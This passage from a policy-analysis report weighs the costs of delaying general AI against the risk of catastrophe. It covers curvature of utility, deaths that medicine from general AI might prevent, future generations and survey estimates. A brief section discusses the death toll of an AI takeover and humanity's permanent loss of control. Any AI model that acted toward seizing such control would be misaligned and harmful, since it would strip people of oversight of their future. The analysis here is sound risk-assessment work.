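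Elminejad and colleagues warn against treating an average of 1 as support for logarithmic utility. A standard utility function uses one number for both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven spending from year to year. Studies of saving suggest a value of about 3 for the dislike of uneven spending, so no single number fits both. The break-even calculation weighs a chance of death against higher income, so attitudes to risk seem more relevant to it than attitudes to timing. But Growiec and Prettner point out that nobody knows how either is related to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

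Economists who build models don't follow this evidence very closely either. Elminejad and colleagues also collected 446 values of curvature that modelers had chosen for their own work. The most common was 10, while the most common estimate from studies was 1. Modelers often pick a high value because they need one to explain another fact, such as why shares earn so much more than bonds.

Hammitt (2026) argues that every method of estimating how the value of income changes as income rises needs strong assumptions, which people do not always recognise, and that analysts therefore have to use judgement. The estimates also all come from incomes that people have had, whereas an eight-point boost to growth from general AI would raise average income to about 55 times today's level within 40 years. Surveys cannot show whether such a large increase would add as little value as these functions predict.

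On this evidence, a curvature between 1 and 2 is reasonable, and 1.3 is a better single guess than 1. The reference case still uses 1, partly because governments use that value and partly because it makes delay harder to justify. A policy that passes at 1 also passes at every higher value in the table.

### The case for a curvature of 1 or less

The best evidence for a low curvature comes from how the value of life changes with income. In the utility functions used here, a 1% rise in income increases the value of a statistical life by γ + 1/v percent, where γ is the curvature and v is the value of a life-year in years of consumption. When v is 6, that is γ + 0.17 percent, so a curvature of 2 implies that people who are 1% richer will pay about 2.2% more for the same small improvement in safety.

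Studies of actual and stated choices find a much smaller increase. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) reports that US regulators typically assumed that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.4% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. *Income elasticity of global values of a statistical life* combines surveys from many countries and estimates a rise of about 0.55% in richer countries and 1% in poorer ones, and it reports that studies of wages in risky jobs give similar results. By the formula above, 0.55% corresponds to a curvature of about 0.4, and even 1% implies a curvature below 1.

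This is a serious problem for the models, because Jones uses the value of a statistical life to set how much survival is worth today, but then relies on a curvature that wrongly predicts how that value changes with income. One possible answer is that the studies compare richer and poorer people who also differ in health, age and the risks they face, so the results may not show what would happen if everyone became richer. Another is that some people misjudge small risks. Neither answer justifies dismissing the evidence, so curvatures below 1 belong in the range.

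They have extreme consequences when growth is fast. In the table, a 28-point boost with a curvature of 0.5 gives 95 points, which would mean that even a 48% chance of extinction could not justify a ten-year delay. Three-quarters of the welfare behind that figure comes from the last ten of the 40 years, when people would be thousands of times as rich as today. Energy and land would probably prevent incomes that high, so the figure reflects the growth assumption more than what people want. With a one-point boost, the same curvature gives 0.92 points, not far above the reference case.

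Growiec and Prettner include low curvatures for a different reason. A few political leaders and heads of AI companies may decide whether to build advanced AI, and their careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks. Jones has made the same point about the entrepreneurs who design AI. Their willingness to take risks may help to predict what will happen, but it is not a reason to value an average person's life less in the break-even calculation, which is about what is worthwhile for that average person.

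The economist Philip Trammell argues that it is a mistake to assume a ceiling on welfare. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would find that more horses make people happier only up to a limit, and they might conclude that growth had little left to offer. Yet a middle-class American today, with medicine, books and telephones, seems better off than anyone could be with horses alone. Growth brought new kinds of goods, and each new kind raised the limit. Standard models therefore "arbitrarily understate the welfare benefits of growth", according to an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023).

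In Trammell's model, people spread their spending evenly over a range of products, and the value of each product levels off as they consume more of it. Welfare therefore has a ceiling if the range is fixed, and the ceiling doubles if the range doubles. If consumption and the range both double, people consume the same amount of each product as before, so an extra dollar is worth as much to them as it was when they were poorer.

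Trammell suggests estimating how fast the range of products grows by comparing how people treat risk with how they save. People seem very averse to risk, which suggests high curvature, but they save for a richer future as if curvature were low. The two behaviours are consistent if people expect to find new things to buy. For example, if people avoid risk as though curvature were 2 and save as though it were 1, the model implies that the range of products grows half as fast as consumption.

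Putting that example into the reference case sharply raises the break-even risk reduction. Suppose the product range grows half as fast as consumption both with and without the delay, and a life-year today is still worth 6 years of consumption. The break-even risk reduction is then about 22 points for the eight-point boost, up from 1.1 with a fixed range, and 2.6 points for the one-point boost, up from 0.38.

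There are reasons to doubt a number that high. Trammell's estimate depends on people disliking risk more than they dislike uneven spending over time. Elminejad and colleagues find this in some of the finance studies, but in the economics studies aversion to risk averages about 1 and aversion to uneven spending about 3. Only products that are very different from existing ones raise the ceiling, and nobody has counted those. Narrow AI might also invent many of them during a delay, so the delay would give up less.

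Still, Trammell's objection applies to general AI more than to most sources of growth, because many people expect general AI to create things that no one can buy today at any price. Anyone who uses a curvature of 2 to argue that delay would sacrifice little also assumes that those inventions would add little to what money can already buy.

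## Counting deaths that earlier general AI might have prevented

Nobody can buy an extra century of healthy life today, but general AI might provide one. Growth forecasts mostly leave this benefit out, so the calculations above do too. Including it makes delay harder to justify, because people who die while waiting for a cure lose the same thing as people who die in a catastrophe.

As explained earlier, with a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth makes a year of life only a sixth more valuable than it is now, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's value, however rich people already are. Jones describes falls in mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person's chance of surviving depends on the sum of the two risks, so medicine that removes one percentage point of ordinary mortality risk offsets one added point of extinction risk.

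### Halving the death rate

Jones adds medical benefits to the all-or-nothing choice between adopting AI and never having it. Without AI, 1% of people in the model die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. If AI succeeds, the death rate falls to 0.5% and life expectancy doubles. The table shows how this changes the cutoff risk.

| Curvature | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
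|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%, and nearly all of the 29% comes from longer lives. By Jones's equation, AI that halved the death rate and did nothing for growth would have a cutoff of about 26%. Much smaller medical gains also matter. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the cutoff at 10% growth would be 9.7%, about twice the figure without any medical gain. (Both are original calculations.)

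The cutoffs would be higher still if Jones did not discount the future. Jones shows that without discounting, doubling a life of 100 years justifies a 50% risk. At the model's discount rate, a doubled life counts as only a third longer. When Jones reduces discounting almost to zero, the cutoff for AI that brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate is above 90% at every curvature in the table. This is partly because Jones's planner also counts later generations, who live longer too.

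The halved death rate is an assumption. Jones argues that AI able to raise growth to 10% would surely also reduce mortality, which is plausible, but the model does not include medicine, so it provides no basis for choosing a half rather than a tenth.

### Where the 97% comes from

In the simplest model, Bostrom counts only years of life and leaves out consumption. The paper is about superintelligence and does not distinguish it precisely from general AI. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery that may kill a patient who would otherwise die later from a disease.

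The cutoff formula is the same as before, with years of life in place of welfare, so it needs just two numbers:

**cutoff risk = 1 − (remaining life without superintelligence ÷ remaining life with it)**

Remaining life without superintelligence is 40 years, as in the reference case. For remaining life with superintelligence, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. About 0.07% of them die each year, and at that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average. One minus 40/1,400 is about 97%.

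Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. But the cutoff would be nearly the same if people lived 14,000 years. It depends much more on whether medicine can stop ageing at all. If life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff is 33%.

The next table applies the formula to other lifespans. Its last two columns use adjustments from Bostrom's later models, either counting each year after launch as twice as good or discounting future years at 3%. The figures are this report's own calculations.

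| Remaining life with superintelligence | Cutoff risk | If life is also twice as good | With a 3% discount rate instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 15% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% | 23% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% | 36% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 44% |

A discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, cuts the 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they count for almost nothing. The reference case does not discount, so its 97% figure does not apply to people who care less about distant years.

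People may also value each additional year less when they already expect a long life. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Studies of how people value length of life suggest a curvature of about 0.26 for years, much lower than the usual estimates for consumption. By itself, this curvature lowers the cutoff only from 97% to 93%, or from 33% to 26% if people gain just 20 years. Together with the 3% discount rate, it lowers the cutoff for 1,400 years to 35%.

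All these cutoffs compare launching now with never launching. To judge a ten-year delay, we need to know how many people would die during those ten years.

### What a year of waiting costs

If general AI would end most deaths as soon as it arrived and make old people young again, a year's delay would mean not saving the people who die that year. Bostrom puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths for 2025 and a population of about 8.2 billion. So roughly 0.76% of humanity dies each year.

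Let d be that share, p the probability of catastrophe if developers launch now, and L the number of years a survivor can then expect to live. Launching now gives an average person (1 − p) × L years. If everyone waits a year and the risk falls by r, the average person gets about (1 − d) × (1 − p + r) × L. Setting the two equal gives, for small d:

**break-even risk reduction for one year ≈ (1 − p) × d**

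L cancels out because a person who dies during the delay and a person who dies in a catastrophe both lose the same L years, so the result is the same whether survivors live for 200 years or 2,000. Before the factor (1 − p) is applied, the break-even risk reduction is therefore about 0.76 percentage points for each year of delay, or about 8 points over ten years. This is more than the 4.6 points that the reference case requires for the lost consumption even with an eight-point growth boost.

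This sum leaves out one benefit of the delay, the year that people live before they face the danger. Including that year lowers the answer by one year in 1,400, or 0.07 percentage points.

People also differ widely from the average. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so waiting a year would not lower their own life expectancy. For an old person with a 10% chance of dying this year, the delay would have to remove nearly ten percentage points of risk to break even.

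### Why Bostrom's model makes short delays look too costly

Bostrom's timing models use a much higher death rate than 0.76%. In Appendix A, he assumes that everyone has the same 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year until superintelligence arrives, a rate chosen to make the average remaining life 40 years. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the next year, more than three times the actual number.

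The number of people who die each year depends on how remaining lifespans are distributed, as well as on their average. If the average is 40 years, a constant death rate implies that one person in 40 dies each year, but if everyone had exactly 40 years left, nobody would die next year. The real world lies between these cases. Most people are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths are decades away, so assuming a constant death rate overstates the number of deaths in the next few years.

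Setting the slope of Appendix A's formula for expected life to zero gives the risk reduction at which one more year of waiting breaks even:

**yearly break-even = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁**

Here m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after it, 1 in 1,400. This is the same rule as before, with the 0.07 points subtracted.

| Probability of catastrophe if launched now | Break-even with Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Break-even with the actual death rate (0.76%) |
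|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 points a year | 0.68 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.31 |

Bostrom's models use a simplified death rate that implies 22% of people die over a decade, when the true figure is about 8%. With the actual death rate, a short delay needs to remove only about 25–30% as much risk to break even. The simplification therefore biases the models towards launching too early when the choice is between launching now and waiting a few years.

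For very long delays, the error is in the opposite direction. The model leaves about one person in 16 still alive after 110 years, although almost nobody lives that long. The simplification matters little in the go/no-go model, which uses only the average remaining life, but it matters a lot for delays of ten years or less.

### If the cures come slowly

General AI probably wouldn't end most deaths immediately. Bostrom notes that with AI systems just short of general AI, mortality would take time to fall substantially, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. Yet in the models the death rate falls to its new level the moment superintelligence is launched. Superintelligence might well design better drugs and shorten the trials, but someone would still have to make the drugs and give them to billions of people.

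Slow cures mostly don't reduce the number of people who would die because of a delay. Suppose the cures reach everyone 15 years after general AI, whenever that is. If general AI comes a year later, so do the cures, and a year's worth of people still miss them. These are different people, who die in 15 years' time instead of next year. There would probably be slightly more of them, since Ritchie and Mathieu report that deaths will rise as the world's population ages.

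The 97% cutoff also changes little if cures come slowly. With Bostrom's death rates and cures that arrive 20 years after launch, it falls to 95%.

A delay would lose fewer lives if the slow steps toward cures could go ahead without general AI. During a ten-year narrow-only policy, researchers could work out how to measure ageing in trials, companies could build factories, and regulators could agree on faster approval. If that work saved five years once general AI arrived, the cures would come five years late instead of ten, and the break-even risk reduction for the lost lives would fall from about 8 points to 4.

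The break-even is also lower if AI medicine cures diseases without reversing ageing. Most people who die are old, and old people cured of one disease often die of another a few years later. Suppose the people saved by AI medicine lived another ten years on average, while the average person would lose 40 years in a catastrophe. The yearly break-even would then be a quarter of 0.76 points, or 0.19 points.

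### If narrow AI can find some of them

A narrow-only policy permits medical AI, so some people in this count would live anyway. The yearly loss is roughly 0.76 points, multiplied by the share of deaths that general AI would prevent and by the share of those deaths that narrow AI could not prevent. As before, the table assumes that the people saved have as much life ahead of them as anyone else.

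| General AI would prevent | Narrow AI prevents none of these | Half of these | Nine-tenths of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all deaths | 0.76 points a year | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Half of deaths | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| A tenth of deaths | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments from narrower AI, or from ordinary research, would justify waiting much longer. The treatments would not have to exist yet. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, because only the first five years would be at the old rate. But Bostrom thinks such treatments are more likely if general AI is several decades away, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are, which is a serious gap because the number of deaths during a delay depends so much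 on them.

Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book calling for a global ban on superintelligence, is much more hopeful about the alternatives. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he points to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI that speeds up medical research. He suggests that people who can't wait could have their brains preserved until doctors learn how to revive them. The page doesn't estimate how many lives these options would save, and no one has yet revived a preserved human brain.

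Other evidence suggests that narrow AI could deliver some, but not all, of the life-saving benefit of general AI. Protein-structure prediction shows that narrow AI can solve important problems in biology. But Epoch AI's breakdown of medical research, described earlier, suggests that much of the work involves running laboratories and directing studies, which narrow tools would do less well. If narrow AI could deliver half of the benefit, the same guess used for growth in the reference case, a ten-year delay would need to reduce risk by about 4 percentage points to make up for the lost lives alone.

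Counting deaths that earlier general AI might have prevented, as well as lost consumption, changes some results far more than others. The calculation below assumes that general AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, so the last column is close to a worst case for delay.

| Growth boost and curvature | Break-even for consumption alone | With half of preventable deaths included |
|---|---|---|
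| 1 point, logarithmic | 0.67 points | 4.6 |
| 8 points, logarithmic | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 8 points, curvature of 2 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

With a one-point boost, the lives matter about six times as much as the consumption. High curvature also supports a delay less than it seemed to earlier, because it reduces the value of extra wealth but not the value of staying alive.

### Objections to the 97% figure

Bostrom claims that launching raises the life expectancy of people now alive if the risk is below 97%. He does not claim that people ought to accept a risk that high. Later in the paper, he adds discounting, risk aversion and progress in safety, and he concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

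A footnote in the paper says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die, which makes the figure harder to defend as a guide to action. The model therefore equates a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call that plan monstrous, and the 97% chance that everyone dies is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no one to carry on. Bostrom has replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to advance, even when the numbers match, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives.

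Jones notes that a 10% chance of human extinction and the certain death of a tenth of the population both give each person a 10% risk of dying, and Jones's planner treats them alike. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower cutoffs.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, objects that Bostrom's paper counts years of well-being instead of asking what people want. He expects that most people would be appalled to be offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse, because they care about their children and about whether humanity continues. Bostrom does discuss concern for family, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want to delay AI for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry it for their grandparents'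 sake.

That answer covers only love between people alive now. Bostrom deliberately leaves concern for people not yet born to other work. In replies to critics, he has said that the focus on existing people may be part of a better view, but is not the correct view all things considered. Anyone who gives future generations much weight should therefore expect a lower cutoff than this model gives.

Haggstrom also argues that no one should take such a gamble without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Yudkowsky likewise complains that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families in danger for a possible cure. This objection would apply even if every number in the model were right, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would raise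 the patient's life expectancy.

Yudkowsky's main argument, however, is about the size of the risk. A delay loses no lives if superintelligence would kill the same people anyway. Bostrom's formula supports this when the risk is high enough. With the actual death rate, the break-even reduction in risk for a year's delay falls to zero when the probability of catastrophe reaches about 91%, and above that level the delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the risk. At a 10% risk, the formula requires a reduction of 0.61 percentage points for each year of delay, because the people who die waiting count against it.

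### The case for counting people now alive

Some of the paper's defenders think its focus on living people is about right, because a theory that counts everyone who might ever live can make the eight billion people alive today count for almost nothing. They also point out that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, run up debts for later generations to repay, and have fewer and fewer children. By this reasoning, a ten-year pause that lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1% is not worthwhile if about 8% of people die during the pause from causes that general AI could have prevented.

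That argument assumes that nearly all those deaths are preventable and that narrow AI would prevent few of them. If general AI would prevent half of deaths and narrow AI could prevent half of those, the loss is about 2% instead of 8%. The pause would still not be justified if it removed one percentage point of risk, but removing two points would roughly justify it.

People's behaviour also supports the argument less than its defenders suggest. Few societies have made defeating ageing a priority, and many people seem to think a child's death is far worse than the death of someone who has had a long life. If they give deaths from a delay between a tenth and a fifth of the weight they give deaths in a catastrophe, the yearly break-even falls from 0.76 points to between 0.08 and 0.15.

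Bostrom thinks this attitude confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. Old people themselves want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health.

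## Future generations and catastrophes short of extinction

The break-even figures above count only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all future births. If possible future people matter as much as living ones, a ten-year delay might be worthwhile for a risk reduction of a millionth of a percentage point. Or it might require a reduction of about two points, which is within the range already found for people alive now. The answer depends mostly on how long humanity would last if it survived AI.

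### Ten million years for one percentage point

The best-known argument for the tiny figure starts with a reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

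Extinction would lose all of those lives, though, while a delay loses only some of them. Suppose the settled future lasts L years, each equally valuable. A delay of D years loses D of them, and a policy that lowers the risk of extinction by r saves r × L years on average. Leaving out the factor (1 − p) as before, the two balance when:

**break-even risk reduction = D / L**

Galaxies last for billions of years. If L, the length of the future in years, is one billion, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, and a longer future would justify a longer delay. By the same formula, a ten-year delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should always choose safety over speed.

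The argument has three main premises: the future is very long, possible people count as much as actual ones, and a delay loses us no more time than its own length. Bostrom also assumes no discounting, but says the conclusion would survive some. The discount rate would have to be very low. At 1% a year, the whole future is worth only about as much as 100 years at today's value, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one year.

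How much people lose from a delay depends on what eventually ends humanity. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers what would happen if all progress came a year sooner. If humanity's end date is fixed, for instance by the sun burning out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, much better quality. If progress itself brings the end, perhaps through a weapon that someone is bound to invent, they skip a year and gain nothing. A year's delay reverses both results, so people lose at most a year at the final quality of life if the end date is fixed, and nothing if it moves with progress.

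A delay could do far more harm if the damage were permanent. In the reference case, an eight-point growth boost with no catch-up leaves the delayed society a third poorer than one that didn't wait. If that gap lasted forever and the society that didn't wait settled at 100 times today's income, the break-even risk reduction under logarithmic utility would be about 3.9 points, whether the future lasted a thousand years or a billion. A permanent gap is hard to believe, because both societies would eventually have the same technology and the same stars to use.

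A permanent ban is easier to imagine, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could go wrong. If humanity would lose most of its long-run potential by never building general AI, a 1% chance that a ten-year ban became permanent would cancel out nearly one percentage point of risk reduction. For anyone who accepts the rest of Bostrom's argument, the risk of a permanent ban matters much more than ten years of lost growth.

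### How long humanity would have to last

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future people count fully but questions whether many of them will exist. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, as some people who worry about extinction believe, humanity can expect to last only a few more centuries. Even if it avoids one danger now, another will probably cause its extinction soon afterwards.

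The table applies this model to a ten-year delay. The figures are original calculations that assume the delay loses ten full years of the future's value. This overstates the loss from a narrow-only policy, under which people go on living and getting richer.

| Risk of extinction in each later century | One percentage point now is worth | A ten-year delay breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 0.000001 points |
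| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.01 |
| 2% | 50 years | 0.2 |
| 20% | 5 years | 2 |

Bostrom's figure of ten million years therefore requires later risks to be extraordinarily low. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) makes a related argument. Bostrom's percentage point is an increase in the chance that humanity reaches its long future. Removing one percentage point of AI risk increases that chance by less, because people who survive AI still have to survive everything else. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk has to average no more than about two in a million per century.

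The usual reply is that the danger is temporary, and that if humanity gets through a "time of perils", the risk may fall and stay very low. Thorstad agrees that this would make safety much more valuable if the dangerous period is short. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Reducing this century's risk by two percentage points is then worth 16 centuries of human life. (The paper's text gives 160, but its table and equation give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 of a century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending a great deal on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

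Thorstad finds little reason to expect such a fall in risk. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would make extinction thousands of times less likely. However, Thorstad sets aside in a footnote the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage other risks. This is a large omission when deciding whether to delay general AI, because many people who fear it also expect a safe version to protect humanity from other dangers. For them, the low-risk rows of the table apply.

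In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that societies will give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, so under good policy, risk can rise at first and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the argument because governments may not choose good policies, since each country would rather let others pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite an estimate that natural disasters pose a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

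Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also contains an argument against delay. If the danger comes from living with a certain level of technology, society should pass through that level quickly. But this result applies when all technologies speed up together, and a narrow-only policy holds back general AI while the others continue. If building general AI is instead a single gamble, delaying it reduces the risk only if people use the time to improve the odds.

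Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and the long futures dominate any average over them. Commenters on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, complain that academic critics pay too little attention to this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity would last a billion years and a 99% chance that it would last 500. The average is about ten million years, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 100,000 years. Some philosophers refuse to let small chances of enormous benefits decide what we should do. That objection is strong when the chance is one in a billion, but most people would not ignore a 1% chance.

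### If possible people do not count

On some views, we have no reason to create happy people. Thorstad mentions versions by Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, and thinks such a view may hold even if the number of possible future people is astronomical, since a trillion lives with zero weight still add up to zero. Extinction is then bad because of what it does to people who exist, and the break-even figures in the earlier sections need no change.

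Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so a world that delays general AI will eventually contain different people from one that doesn't. Bostrom points out that such a policy therefore makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off. Someone who cares only about effects on particular people then has little reason to count future generations, even the people who will in fact be born, and faces the same trade-off as before between extinction and deaths during a delay.

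A compromise between the two views is less moderate than it sounds. Suppose that, if humanity survives, 10 billion people live on Earth at any time for a million years. That is about 30,000 times as many years of life as everyone alive today has left. Even if each future year counts only a thousandth as much as a present one, future people still outweigh living people by about 30 to 1. In the reference case with an eight-point growth boost, the break-even risk reduction would fall from 4.6 points to about 0.15. (This original calculation treats a year of anyone's life as equally valuable and assumes that the delay costs future people ten years.)

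### Longer lives and larger populations

Caring more about the future makes people more cautious in some cases but not all. Jones tests this in the all-or-nothing choice described earlier, for AI that brings infinite consumption. With a curvature of 2 and no medical benefits, much lower discounting reduces the cutoff risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoff approaches zero as discounting does, because a patient planner can wait for ordinary growth and sees little reason to gamble.

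If AI also halves the death rate, lower discounting instead raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because of population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years, the population is about 150 times what it would have been without AI. When the planner adds up everyone's welfare, a future without AI is worth about 180 years of life for today's population, and a future with AI is worth about 2,000. A 9% chance of 2,000 years is as good as a certain 180 years, so the planner accepts up to a 91% chance of extinction.

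Jones argues that the result does not require endless population growth. Suppose the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. The population eventually doubles and then stays constant, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a 50% risk. But if food, land or energy fixed the population's size, longer lives would leave room for fewer births, and the total number of years lived would not change. The cutoff in Jones's patient case would then return to 3.1%. So the high cutoffs come from valuing additional people, and someone who gives possible people no weight can't use those cutoffs to justify the risk.

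The same assumption matters for a delay. If Jones's patient planner waits ten years for an AI that brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, and gets none of its benefits in the meantime, the break-even risk reduction is 5.2 percentage points. Most of that comes from extra deaths during the delay, which leave the population permanently 5% smaller. If the population is the same size with and without the delay, the break-even falls to 0.7 points. (Both are original calculations.) Bostrom's much smaller figures depend on the delayed society catching up, which Jones's population never does.

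### When a catastrophe leaves survivors

AI could also cause a disaster that most people survive. If the disaster does a fraction f of the harm that extinction would do, preventing it is worth only that fraction as much, so a delay has to remove more of the risk:

**required fall in probability ≈ break-even risk reduction for extinction ÷ f**

Suppose a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity and leave everyone else unharmed. Counting only people alive now, f is 10%. In the reference case, the required fall is 6.7 points for a one-point growth boost and 46 points for an eight-point boost. If the probability of the disaster is 10%, a delay could be worthwhile with the smaller boost only if it removed about two-thirds of the risk. With the larger boost, no delay could be worthwhile unless the probability was at least 44%.

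A delay may reduce several dangers at once, and the benefits add up. If it removes one percentage point of extinction risk and five points of risk from a disaster one-tenth as bad, that is equivalent to removing 1.5 points of extinction risk. Survey estimates need the same conversion when their definition of catastrophe includes outcomes milder than extinction.

The fraction f also depends on whose welfare counts. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. For people now alive, the first war is 99% as bad as the second. But if the survivors rebuild within a thousand years, and humanity then lasts a billion years, the first war eliminates only about a millionth of the future that the second would destroy. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should therefore worry much less about recoverable disasters, even terrible ones,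 than about extinction.

Permanent loss of human control over AI is the opposite case. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that a takeover by AI systems would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. It adds that whether the expected death toll is 25% or 90% shouldn't change most people's actions much. But in a calculation that counts only those deaths, with an eight-point boost, a delay would have to lower the probability of takeover by about 18 points if the expected toll is 25%, and by about 5 points if it is 90%.

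Deaths are a poor measure of this outcome, however, because the survivors and all their descendants would also lose control of their future. Recovery time can't measure it either, because there would be no recovery. If AI systems treated people well, f might be small for those now alive. It could still be close to 1 for someone who values what humanity might have become, which is why Bostrom counts a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential risk even if nobody dies. If people's lives became worse than not living at all, f would be greater than 1.

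Dividing the break-even reduction for extinction by the share of people killed also gives the wrong answer for anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths. A person can think this without giving any weight to possible people, because extinction would also end every culture and leave every human project unfinished. Suppose those losses make extinction twice as bad as the deaths alone. With an eight-point boost, the break-even reduction for extinction falls from 4.6 points to 2.3. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is no worse than before, so delay must still cut its risk by 46 points to break even. Dividing 2.3 by 10% would give only 23 points, half the correct answer, because the disaster is now only 5% as bad as extinction.

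## Choosing the risk estimate and finding the share that must be removed

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from below 0.01% to above 95%. In the reference case with a one-point growth boost, a ten-year delay breaks even if it removes 0.67 percentage points of risk, before applying the factor (1 − p). That reduction is less than 1% of the total risk under the highest estimates, but it exceeds the total risk under the lowest.

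The required share of risk removed is the break-even risk reduction divided by p, the total probability of catastrophe without the delay:

**required share = (1 − p) × (U_G / U_N − 1) ÷ p**

If p is 5%, the break-even reduction is 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.63 points, so the policy has to remove about 13% of the risk. If p is 0.4%, the break-even reduction is 0.66 points, which is more than the whole risk, so no policy could achieve it. Immediate catch-up after the delay would lower the break-even reduction to 0.09 points, or about a quarter of the risk. The table gives original calculations for other levels of risk.

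| Total risk without the delay | Required share, no catch-up | Required share, immediate catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.4% | Impossible | 24% |
| 1% | 66% | 9% |
| 2% | 33% | 5% |
| 5% | 13% | 2% |
| 10% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Doubling the risk, p, more than halves the required share, because the factor (1 − p) also falls. Several of the best-known survey medians lie between 0.4% and 5%. As the risk rises across that range, the required share falls from an impossible level to a fairly modest one.

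### The surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

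The median for outcomes like extinction has been at least 5% in every published round. In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the method that the 2024 results were coming soon. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of only 2% from a different team's 2019 survey of researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both superforecasters and specialists. In its 2022 tournament, participants separately estimated the probability of human extinction and the probability that at least 10% of the world's population would die within a five-year period, as 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

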